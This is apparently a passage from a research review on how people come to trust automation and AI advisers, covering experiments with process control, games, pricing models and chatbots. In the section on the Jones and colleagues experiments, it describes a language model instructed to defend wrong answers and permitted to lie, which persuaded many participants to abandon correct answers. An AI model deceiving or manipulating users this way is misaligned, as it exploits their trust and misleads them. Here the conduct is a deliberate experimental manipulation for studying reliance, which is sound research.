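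The partial recovery in trust fits the idea that people cope better with errors they can predict. An operator who has learned how a faulty pump behaves can allow for it, and may have good reason to trust the automation more than when the fault first appeared. But she might just have got used to a pump that is still losing milk. Trust would rise in either case, so telling them apart would require measuring how well she ran the plant.

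In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to the automation when disturbances made manual control difficult. Some kept control by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Being able to foresee that the automation would do better may not be enough to make a person use it. John Lee's dissertation links the use of automation to trust combined with confidence in one's own skill.

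### Predictability as a stage of trust

Muir and Moray also used the milk plant to study when predictability matters as trust grows. Muir had adapted the three bases of trust that Rempel and colleagues proposed for couples, and expected trust in a machine to rest first on predictability, then on dependability, and then on faith. Predictability meant the perceived consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability meant how far the operator could rely on the machine as a whole, and faith meant an expectation that it would perform in future situations that its record did not cover.

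Operators rated the machine on each of these, and the researchers examined which rating best predicted overall trust at successive stages of experience. The order was reversed, with faith the best predictor at the start, then dependability, and predictability only at the end. A plausible reason is that newcomers have no record to base predictions on and must take the machine on faith.

Later researchers have not been able to reproduce Muir and Moray's result. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the original procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Their participants used automatic control more often than manual control, unlike Muir and Moray's, so the two groups may have been judging different experiences. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap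 of faith?*, then ran two more experiments, one with engineering students because the original participants had studied engineering. In both, dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later.

The same five researchers wrote both papers, so an independent replication would still be useful. The samples can also be very small. The first replication in Jieun Lee's thesis had 12 participants, so chance could easily change which of the three related predictors was best. Her thesis does report that dependability also predicted trust best in a simulation of partly automated driving. Together, these studies give little reason to believe that trust in machines starts from either faith or predictability.

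The researchers measured perceived predictability by asking people how consistent the machine seemed, then compared the answers with how much people trusted it. They did not vary the machine's actual predictability to test whether people relied more wisely on a more predictable machine.

### Errors that people can learn to correct

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) varied how predictable a machine's errors were. Thirty people played a video game in which they defended cities by shooting down missiles. A software agent aimed the gun, but players could take over the aiming at any time. Only the players could fire.

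Each player worked with five agents, one of which aimed perfectly. The other four had some random error in their aim. Two of these were predictable because they also erred in the same direction, such as too high and too far left, throughout a player's time with them. The researchers adjusted the agents so that predictable and unpredictable ones did equally well in simulations without a player. The two accurate agents hit about 70 per cent of the missiles on their own, and the two inaccurate ones about 30 per cent. Players spent three 90-second rounds with each agent, and the rounds became progressively harder.

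| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round the player spent aiming | Workload | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| Accurate, predictable errors | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Accurate, unpredictable errors | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Inaccurate, predictable errors | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate, unpredictable errors | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

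When the agent was accurate, players did better on every measure if its errors were predictable. They destroyed more missiles, took over the aiming for half as long, reported less workload and trusted the agent more. A player who knows that the agent always aims too high and too far left can make the same small correction each time, whereas with unpredictable errors she has to judge each shot separately.

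Players with the accurate, predictable agent also did better than either party alone. They destroyed 82 per cent of the missiles, compared with 64 per cent for players without an agent and about 70 per cent for the agent. This comparison resembles the strict test of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. When the agent's errors were unpredictable, players did barely better than the agent alone. Aiming time does not show whether players intervened on the right shots, but it would be hard for those with the predictable agent to destroy so many more missiles while intervening on the wrong ones.

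Predictable errors helped much less when the agents were inaccurate. Players trusted both inaccurate agents equally little, so they evidently did not mistake a consistent agent for a good one. Workload was slightly lower when the errors were predictable, but players still did no better than they had without an agent. (The paper's table marks the difference in aiming time as significant, but its text describes it as not significant.) Across all rounds, trust correlated more strongly with how long players had to aim for themselves (−0.80) than with the share of missiles they destroyed (0.61), perhaps because having to take over is a very noticeable sign that an agent is failing.

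These results conflict less with the flight simulation results than they seem to. In the flight simulation, the error rate was steady, but operators could not tell which malfunction the routine would miss. Experience therefore gave them a reason to check less often without helping them decide when to check. In the missile game, overall accuracy was the same whether or not the errors were predictable, but players could learn the direction of the error and therefore how to respond. The theory in the previous section implies the same difference.

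But the experiments differed in other ways that might explain the results. Operators in the flight simulation worked for two hours and became careless only after about 20 minutes, whereas players had four and a half minutes with each agent. Daronnat and colleagues acknowledge that longer interactions could lead to complacency, and they had players do the firing themselves to make it less likely. Players could also easily see a missed shot, whereas the light stayed green during a missed malfunction, which then disappeared. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary both how steady the error rate is and the pattern of the errors in one long task, with other work competing for attention.

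How a user learns about the errors may also matter. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

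Students who heard the explanation knew something about how the aid worked and why it made errors, but not necessarily which photographs would mislead it. An explanation can make a mistake seem excusable without helping anyone spot the next one. People may then accept more of the aid's advice, both right and wrong, like Ben in the earlier example of three users. Players in the missile game had no explanation, but they could see from each shot the error they needed to correct.

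### Unannounced drops in reliability

A user who is used to a steady error rate may also be slow to notice when it changes. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large an unannounced drop in reliability must be before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In a training phase, usually of 60 cases, they learned how reliable the aid was. In the next 100 cases, they checked its individual outputs and pressed a button if they thought its overall reliability had fallen.

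Each participant went through 12 such scenarios. The aid's initial reliability was 75 or 90 per cent, its errors were either false alarms or misses, and its reliability then fell by ten percentage points, by five or not at all. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the reports, and its coefficients give the chance that a typical participant had reported a fall by the end of the 100 cases:

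| Actual fall in reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People needed time to notice even the larger fall, of ten points. By the same calculation, only about one in seven would have reported it after 20 cases, and about half after 40. This is understandable, because an aid that has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent makes on average eight errors in 40 cases instead of four, and a user can easily attribute the four extra to chance. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's estimates of reliability lagged behind the true level.

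The researchers summarise their results as the fall in reliability that half the participants would report. After 100 cases, this was 2.5 percentage points for an aid that began at 75 per cent and 4.6 points for one that began at 90. They suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance. That would be a form of the premature commitment that Parasuraman and colleagues had in mind, although here the starting level of reliability did make a difference.

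In the table, people who began with the better aid were slower to report a small fall, but they were also much less likely to report one that had not happened. The chance of a report rose more steeply with the size of the fall when the aid began at 90 per cent, so these participants were better at distinguishing an aid that had got worse from one that had not. Five extra errors in 100 cases are easier to notice when the usual number is ten than when it is 25. A high threshold for reporting a fall may therefore be reasonable caution, unless missing a fall does much more harm than making a false report.

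All these participants knew that reliability might fall, and their task required them to check the aid's outputs as they went along. A user who checks less often because the aid has been steady will see less evidence of a drop. If she checks one case in five, she needs about 200 cases to verify as many answers as the participants did in 40.

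## Experiments in which people predict a model's answers or its errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people directly what they expected a model to answer, whereas most of the experiments with operators inferred people's expectations from their behaviour. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of apartments in one part of New York with help from a statistical model. In two of the experiments, they also had to guess the model's estimate before seeing it. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and several turned out to be wrong.

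Everyone saw the same eight facts about an apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and the same estimate from the model. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either saw its formula or had a "black box" that showed only the result. With two inputs, the formula was almost simple enough to work out in one's head:

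estimate = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, seeing the true price of each, and then priced twelve more without feedback. Four groups had a model to help them, and a fifth worked without one. The gap between a participant's guess at the model's estimate and the actual estimate measures how well she could predict the model. The gap between the model's estimate and her own final price measures how closely she followed it.

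People who saw the two-input formula were by far the best at predicting the model's answers, yet they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate on average than the participants' final estimates. The researchers designed the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants with the two-input formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant in the second experiment, which repeated the first with prices a tenth as high.

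People who saw the model's formula with all eight coefficients predicted its answers less accurately than the other groups did, and their own price estimates were the least accurate of any group with a model.

The last two apartments had odd layouts. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives about $1.5 million for it, but $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated figure than people who could not. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the researchers could compare estimates with its selling price. Participants without a model came closest to that price, followed by those with a black box and then those who saw a formula.

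The table gives these differences in standard deviations, which measure how much participants varied from one another. The figures are approximate conversions of the paper's test statistics.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (lower prices) | Experiment 3 (own estimates first) | Experiment 4 | Experiment 4, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage in predicting the model: two-input formula over all other versions | 0.88 | 0.98 | – | – | – |
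| Difference in following it on ordinary apartments: two-input formula and eight-input black box | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | – | – |
| Failure to correct the three-bathroom estimate: formula over black box | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Showing participants the method made them worse at correcting its mistakes, though this effect was modest compared with the effect on prediction. They could predict the model's answer but did not allow for its error. The researchers had used the same formula to find that error, by noticing the large coefficient for bathrooms and inventing an apartment to exploit it. A visible method lets people work out where it fails, but they have to look for the failures, and the participants were occupied with pricing apartments.

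### Why people missed the mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. A display full of numbers might distract people from the apartment itself. The other possible cause was anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final figure with their guess at the model's estimate still on the screen, and that guess could have pulled the figure towards it. People who knew the formula guessed that the estimate for the three-bathroom apartment would be high, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. Predicting the model badly may therefore have helped them, because their low guesses pulled their final figures in the right direction.

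In the fourth experiment, 800 people used only the two-input model and were not asked to guess. Those who saw the formula still corrected the inflated estimates less, so anchoring on a guess can't fully explain the effect. Half the participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people moved further from the inflated estimates, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a detectable disadvantage.

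The researchers take this as support for information overload. But the formula had only two coefficients and a constant, and participants may also have found the model's figures more reasonable because they could see how they were calculated, a possibility the researchers had raised before the first experiment. If understanding the model made its figures more persuasive in general, however, people who saw the formula should have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not. Under either explanation, the warning helped because it identified the cases to doubt, which participants had not done from the formula alone.

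In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its estimates and revised their own. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. They had already studied each apartment, and the screen showed their own earlier estimate instead of their guess at the model's. The researchers suggest that decision makers should record their own estimates before seeing a model's. This is sensible but needs a direct test, because the experiment differed from the first two in several ways at once.

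A pilot for this experiment also confirmed a problem with measuring reliance on a predictable adviser. Participants priced an apartment, saw the model's estimate and revised their own before going on to the next apartment. Even before seeing the model's estimate for an apartment, those with the simple formula gave estimates closer to it than other participants did. They had apparently learned how the model priced bathrooms and floor area, so comparing their estimates before and after the advice would have understated the model's influence.

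### Learning where an adviser fails

Unlike people in the apartment experiments, who had to infer the errors from the method, participants in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) knew nothing about the method but could learn from experience when the adviser was wrong. In a game, they inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's verdict on an object or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and using the button earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when the chance of an error was below 20 per cent. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could not judge the objects unaided and had to know when Marvin would be wrong to score well.

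The researchers call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A user's idea of this boundary is part of her mental model of the system, the simplified picture she uses to predict it. In one version of the game, Marvin erred only on small circles. One participant lost money on a small red circle and learned to overrule Marvin on those. She then wrongly trusted Marvin on small blue circles several times. She learned to overrule Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

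Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Participants scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more features to track.

Participants also learned the pattern more easily when Marvin's errors were more consistent. In some versions, Marvin erred on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern, and never on others. Participants still improved with practice, although the exceptions made the pattern harder to learn. In another version, Marvin erred on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of those that did not. Participants barely improved in this version, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to half.

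Some of this failure may come from the payoffs. Accepting Marvin's verdict outside the pattern earned 4 cents every time when Marvin never erred there, but an average of only 1 cent when it erred there 15 per cent of the time, so participants had much less to gain from learning the pattern. The groups were also small, at 25 people each. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, but this would also have removed some who tried and did not learn, so the results may overstate the average user's performance.

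People playing the game nevertheless learned to predict errors and used that knowledge to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a retrospective on an explainable AI research programme, describes a similar result in a combat game. Researchers planted faults in the AI systems that fought alongside the participants. One system stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood the faults made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also prevent a fault, for instance by luring enemies out of that part of the map. People who can work out such a rule may be better players anyway, which could account for some of their success. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier research in which teams tended to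 perform better when people perceived the AI more accurately.

*Brittle AI* suggests that a simpler, more consistent system may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one. Bansal and colleagues likewise advise developers to weigh a small loss of accuracy against the benefit of errors that users can learn to predict. The value of this trade-off depends on whether users get the chance to learn those errors. Marvin's users saw the result of every decision, but the bakery owner may wait a year to find out whether the chatbot was right.

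She may not have to discover the errors herself. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers, who learn a system's weaknesses by testing it, describe to users how it performs on particular groups of cases. Her friends' remark that the chatbot is good on budgets and bad on licensing is such a description.

### Updates that change the errors

Users' knowledge of a system's errors can mislead them when the system changes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion study, examines whether updates are compatible with what users have learned. An update is fully compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right.

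*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the same work, reports a 150-round experiment in which an update after round 75 raised the adviser's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Compatible updates improved the combined performance of person and adviser, but incompatible updates reduced it despite the higher accuracy.

Marvin's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose an adviser is correct on 80 of 100 objects and a user has learned to recognise the 20 on which it errs. She accepts the 80 correct verdicts and earns 320 cents. An update could raise the number of correct verdicts to 85 either by fixing five errors and adding none, or by fixing 15 and adding ten new ones.

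| Earnings on 100 objects | Before the update | Five errors corrected, none added | 15 errors corrected, ten added |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who keeps to the old pattern | 320 cents | 320 cents | 120 cents |
| User who accepts every verdict | 0 cents | 100 cents | 100 cents |

After the incompatible update, the user who had learned the errors earns 200 cents less, while the user who had learned nothing earns 100 cents more. The first user can recover by learning the new pattern, but until she does, each new error she accepts costs her as much as she earns from four correct verdicts.

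Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training method that penalizes new errors, so developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

### Predicting language models

Marvin's errors depended on size, shape and colour. A language model's errors seldom depend on so few features, so users have to judge from a few answers what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from performance on one question to another. People did this in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could therefore do worse than a weaker one on the questions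 people chose to give it.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared models' errors with how difficult people found the questions. The models did better on easier questions, but even the larger and more refined ones were not reliable on any range of easy questions. They also declined fewer questions than earlier models and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking them frequently missed. Newer systems have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither study shows where current models fail, though the work of Vafa and colleagues is still useful evidence of how people generalise.

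*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people avoid a tool that fails at things they find easy. In the experiment, 577 adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and predicted each time whether it would succeed. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, choosing either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether a bid was high enough, so participants did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them.

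Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen, and who cared only about her average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one failure and five, participants therefore lowered their bids by 6 cents, compared with 20 for such a person. They had to write their own instructions to the tool at this stage and may have doubted their ability to do so, but that would explain the low bids better than the small drop.

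Failures on simple diagrams reduced bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But failures on simple diagrams slightly lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them, so attitudes and behaviour again differed. Anthis and colleagues had expected these failures to make the tool seem less predictable. They suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, just as they rely on calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Both patterns in the experiment were probably about equally easy to see.

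The suggestion is plausible, but the main analysis compared average bids and did not test whether people bid more for the kinds of diagram that the tool drew well, as they would if they were using the pattern. Because the researchers chose the failures, the experiment also can't show whether people have become better at predicting real language models since 2024.

### Explanations and feedback

If a system's record is a poor guide to its errors, an explanation with each answer might be a better one. But Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation of a language model's answer can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached it. Someone who studies such explanations may learn a method that the model does not use.

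*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with feedback in two experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants estimated the chance that couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. They then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the system's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

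The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the system's estimate. They call this behavioural trust, although in Lee and See's terms it is reliance. Feedback increased reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by at most about half as much, and not reliably. Neither improved the accuracy of people's final estimates much.

Relying more on the system was reasonable, since it was more accurate on average than the participants. But they saw only a dozen couples, including two for practice, and could hardly have learned which kinds of couple it misjudged. The feedback mainly showed how accurate the system was overall.

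Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, examined how people use additional information about a system's reasoning. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the model was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

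People made the right decision 61.8 per cent of the time with the overall verdict alone and 66.9 per cent of the time with everything. Mishra and colleagues call this share appropriate reliance, although it is only the accuracy of final decisions. They also report separately how people treated right and wrong advice. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened with a worse adviser if people had still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates.

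| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions, adviser right 75% of the time | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right decisions, adviser right 50% of the time | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Right decisions, adviser right 25% of the time | 49.8% | 45.9% |

People who saw more information followed more of the advice. This made their decisions more accurate because three-quarters of the advice was right, though accepting all of it would have raised their accuracy further, to 75 per cent. With an adviser that was right half the time, the extra information would have made almost no difference to accuracy. The evidence that people followed more of the wrong advice is weaker than the evidence that they followed more of the right advice, partly because each person saw only four wrong verdicts.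 Nothing in the results suggests that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

Seeing the separate verdicts conflict changed almost nothing, although the researchers had expected the verdicts to help most in that case, because a conflict might alert people to a possible error. Seeing them agree raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent.

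The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement among the separate verdicts, often a good sign, did not make the advice any more likely to be right. All the verdicts also came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Participants got no feedback on their decisions, so they could not find out that the agreement they were relying on was uninformative.

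## Experiments with chatbots that are consistently right or wrong

Marvin's users in the assembly-line game saw the outcome of every decision, but people who consult a chatbot often never find out whether it was right. A chatbot can also argue with its users, which Marvin could not do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how accurate such an adviser is and use that knowledge.

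In all four preregistered experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, the jar was half full on day 9, but day 5 sounds plausible. In the first experiment, participants got 49 per cent of the answers right, no better than guessing.

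Each participant then texted with an adviser about five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, and answered each question again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the adviser's answer. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but they didn't know it had been instructed to persuade them.

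The adviser's error rate was steady over four conversations. A user who knows that the rate is 0 or 100 per cent can predict whether the next answer will be right, but she can't predict the answer itself unless she knows which option is correct.

### The effect of feedback

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the "Hint" version, the adviser named an answer but gave no reasons.

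| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Participants' confidence in their own answer | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
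| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They followed the always-right chatbot much more often than the always-wrong one, so they had learned something about the chatbot's accuracy. But on the fifth question, 61 per cent still switched to the answer of a chatbot that had been wrong all four previous times. They had been least sure about this question, which made them easier to persuade.

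In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same kind of conversations without feedback, and whether the chatbot was always right or always wrong made no difference. Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and it produced the same result. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48 per cent of participants and the always-right one 38 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

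In the third experiment, the fifth conversation was about the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot defended a wrong answer whatever its record. Among participants with feedback, 67 per cent followed the chatbot with the good record and 21 per cent followed the one with the bad record. These figures don't show appropriate reliance. The 67 per cent gave up a right answer that they had been almost certain of, because the chatbot's good record had made them more vulnerable to its first error.

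Their decision was still reasonable, because the feedback had shown them that the chatbot was right in all four conversations and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. But they had learned only how often the chatbot was wrong, which could not help them recognise an exception.

The first experiment shows this more directly, because the chatbot was right in about half of the final conversations. Participants switched to its answer in 76 per cent of cases when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance was 0.76 and relative self-reliance was 0.18. The two add up to 0.94, so there is no sign that participants could tell right advice from wrong.

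People can quickly tell a chatbot that is always right from one that is always wrong, but they would need far more than four conversations to tell a good chatbot from a mediocre one. A chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of being right four times in a row, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has a 13 per cent chance. Few real chatbots are likely to resemble the always-wrong one, which failed because of its instructions, not because the questions were too hard.

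### Why people did not learn without feedback

Participants without feedback resisted some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which were about questions they had answered confidently, the chatbot persuaded 81 per cent of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But after rejecting its arguments, they did not become more sceptical of the chatbot in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

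Participants' opinions of the chatbot changed more than their behaviour. In the second experiment, they rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the always-right chatbot an average of 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, yet they followed both equally often. Even with feedback, people who had used the always-wrong chatbot rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just followed it. Attitudes were also a poor guide to behaviour in the experiments with operators.

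In earlier experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), people learned without feedback how good an adviser was. One way is to notice how often the adviser agrees with them. Suppose a user is right on 80 per cent of two-option questions. If their errors are independent, an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with her on 74 per cent of the questions, and one that is right 10 per cent of the time will agree on 26 per cent. She can therefore tell the two advisers apart without being told the correct answers.

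Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that every participant had answered exactly two of the first four correctly, and the chatbot agreed with her on two, no matter how accurate it was. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of feedback, but it probably understates what people can learn without feedback. Someone who knows a subject well would notice that a bad chatbot kept contradicting her. The bakery owner is a beginner in the matters she asks about, so she has less knowledge to judge it by.

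### Independent thought or a shortcut

An adviser that has been consistently wrong might make a user wary, so that she examines each argument. If so, she should be better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice than someone whose adviser has always been right. Alternatively, she might learn that its advice is bad and stop examining the arguments. She should then be worse at telling right advice from wrong than someone whose adviser has been right half the time, because that person can't judge the advice by the adviser's record alone.

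Jones and colleagues tested both predictions in the first experiment by measuring how much further people's confidence moved towards the chatbot's answer when that answer was right than when it was wrong. This difference was about 37 percentage points larger with the half-right chatbot than with the always-wrong one, as the shortcut idea predicts. It was about 28 points smaller with the always-wrong chatbot than with the always-right one, the opposite of what the idea of independent thought predicts.

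Both results were statistically significant, but only 37 people had the chatbot that was always wrong before the final conversation, and it was right in that conversation for only some of them. Neither result was significant when the researchers looked at whether people switched answers instead of how their confidence changed. They advise caution, partly because they found no overall tendency for people to follow right advice more than wrong advice.

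The hints in the third experiment also support the shortcut idea. A hint contains no argument to examine, so participants could use it only as a cue. With feedback, 25 per cent followed the hint from an adviser that had always been right, and 6 per cent followed the hint from one that had always been wrong. The odds of switching were about five times as high with the always-right adviser for hints and about eight times as high for conversations, but the difference between hints and conversations was not significant on the researchers' main measure. The adviser's record affected confidence more in conversations, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). People may therefore have learned much the same thing from both kinds of adviser: whether its answers were worth following.

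If so, the shortcut had only a weak effect when the chatbot could argue. A user who judged the always-wrong chatbot by its record alone would have rejected every answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent arguments may distract people from its poor record.

### Whether people reversed the advice

None of the experiments tested directly whether participants did the opposite of what the always-wrong chatbot advised, though doing so would in theory have made it as useful as an infallible one. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant, so participants who reversed its advice and those who ignored it would both have kept their original answers.

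The first experiment suggests that people, on average, still followed the always-wrong chatbot. Participants were so unsure of their answers to the final question that the researchers expected about 40 per cent to switch even if they ignored the chatbot. If they had reversed its advice, hardly anyone should have switched, but 61 per cent did. The 40 per cent figure is calculated from participants' stated confidence, because no group answered the question a second time without advice. In the third experiment, 79 per cent of participants with feedback kept their answer when the always-wrong chatbot disagreed, but they had been 95 per cent confident in that answer and had little reason to switch anyway.

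The conversations in which the chatbot agreed with the participant would better test whether people reversed the always-wrong chatbot's advice, because anyone who did so would have abandoned an answer it endorsed. The published comparisons between the groups leave these conversations out. In the third experiment, people's confidence in an answer fell by an average of 8 points after the chatbot agreed with it, across all the groups that talked to the chatbot. That might reflect suspicion, but the researchers had picked answers in which people were unusually confident, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people give them again.

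Participants also had good reasons not to reverse the advice. On two-option questions, an adviser that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row. If a user thinks that guessing advisers are 100 times as common as always-wrong ones, then after four errors she should put the chance that hers is always wrong at about 14 per cent, and the chance that its next answer is right at about 43 per cent. She should therefore give its advice little weight in either direction. The participants with feedback did not know why the chatbot had failed. They rated it almost equally likely that the always-wrong chatbot had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

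### Chatbots and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online discussed their questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. The advisers had been either always right or right half the time, and each participant was now about equally sure of their own answers in all five conversations.

Across all the conversations, people settled on the chatbot's answer 83 per cent of the time and on the human adviser's answer 65 per cent of the time. The chatbot already had an advantage in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in that conversation, the chatbot persuaded 83 per cent and the human advisers persuaded 50 per cent.

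The experiment compared a capable language model with non-experts arguing about unfamiliar questions. These human advisers had answered the same difficult questions themselves before the researchers told them which answer to defend. In 48 per cent of conversations, it was the one they had rejected. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. When defending a right answer, they made a false statement in 35 per cent of conversations, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile high, compared with about 5 per cent for the chatbot.

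It also does not show that people prefer advice from machines, because the researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Almost everyone who talked to the chatbot guessed correctly that it was an AI system, but those who talked to a person were split almost evenly between guessing human and AI. In this second group, the guess made no detectable difference to how often participants switched.

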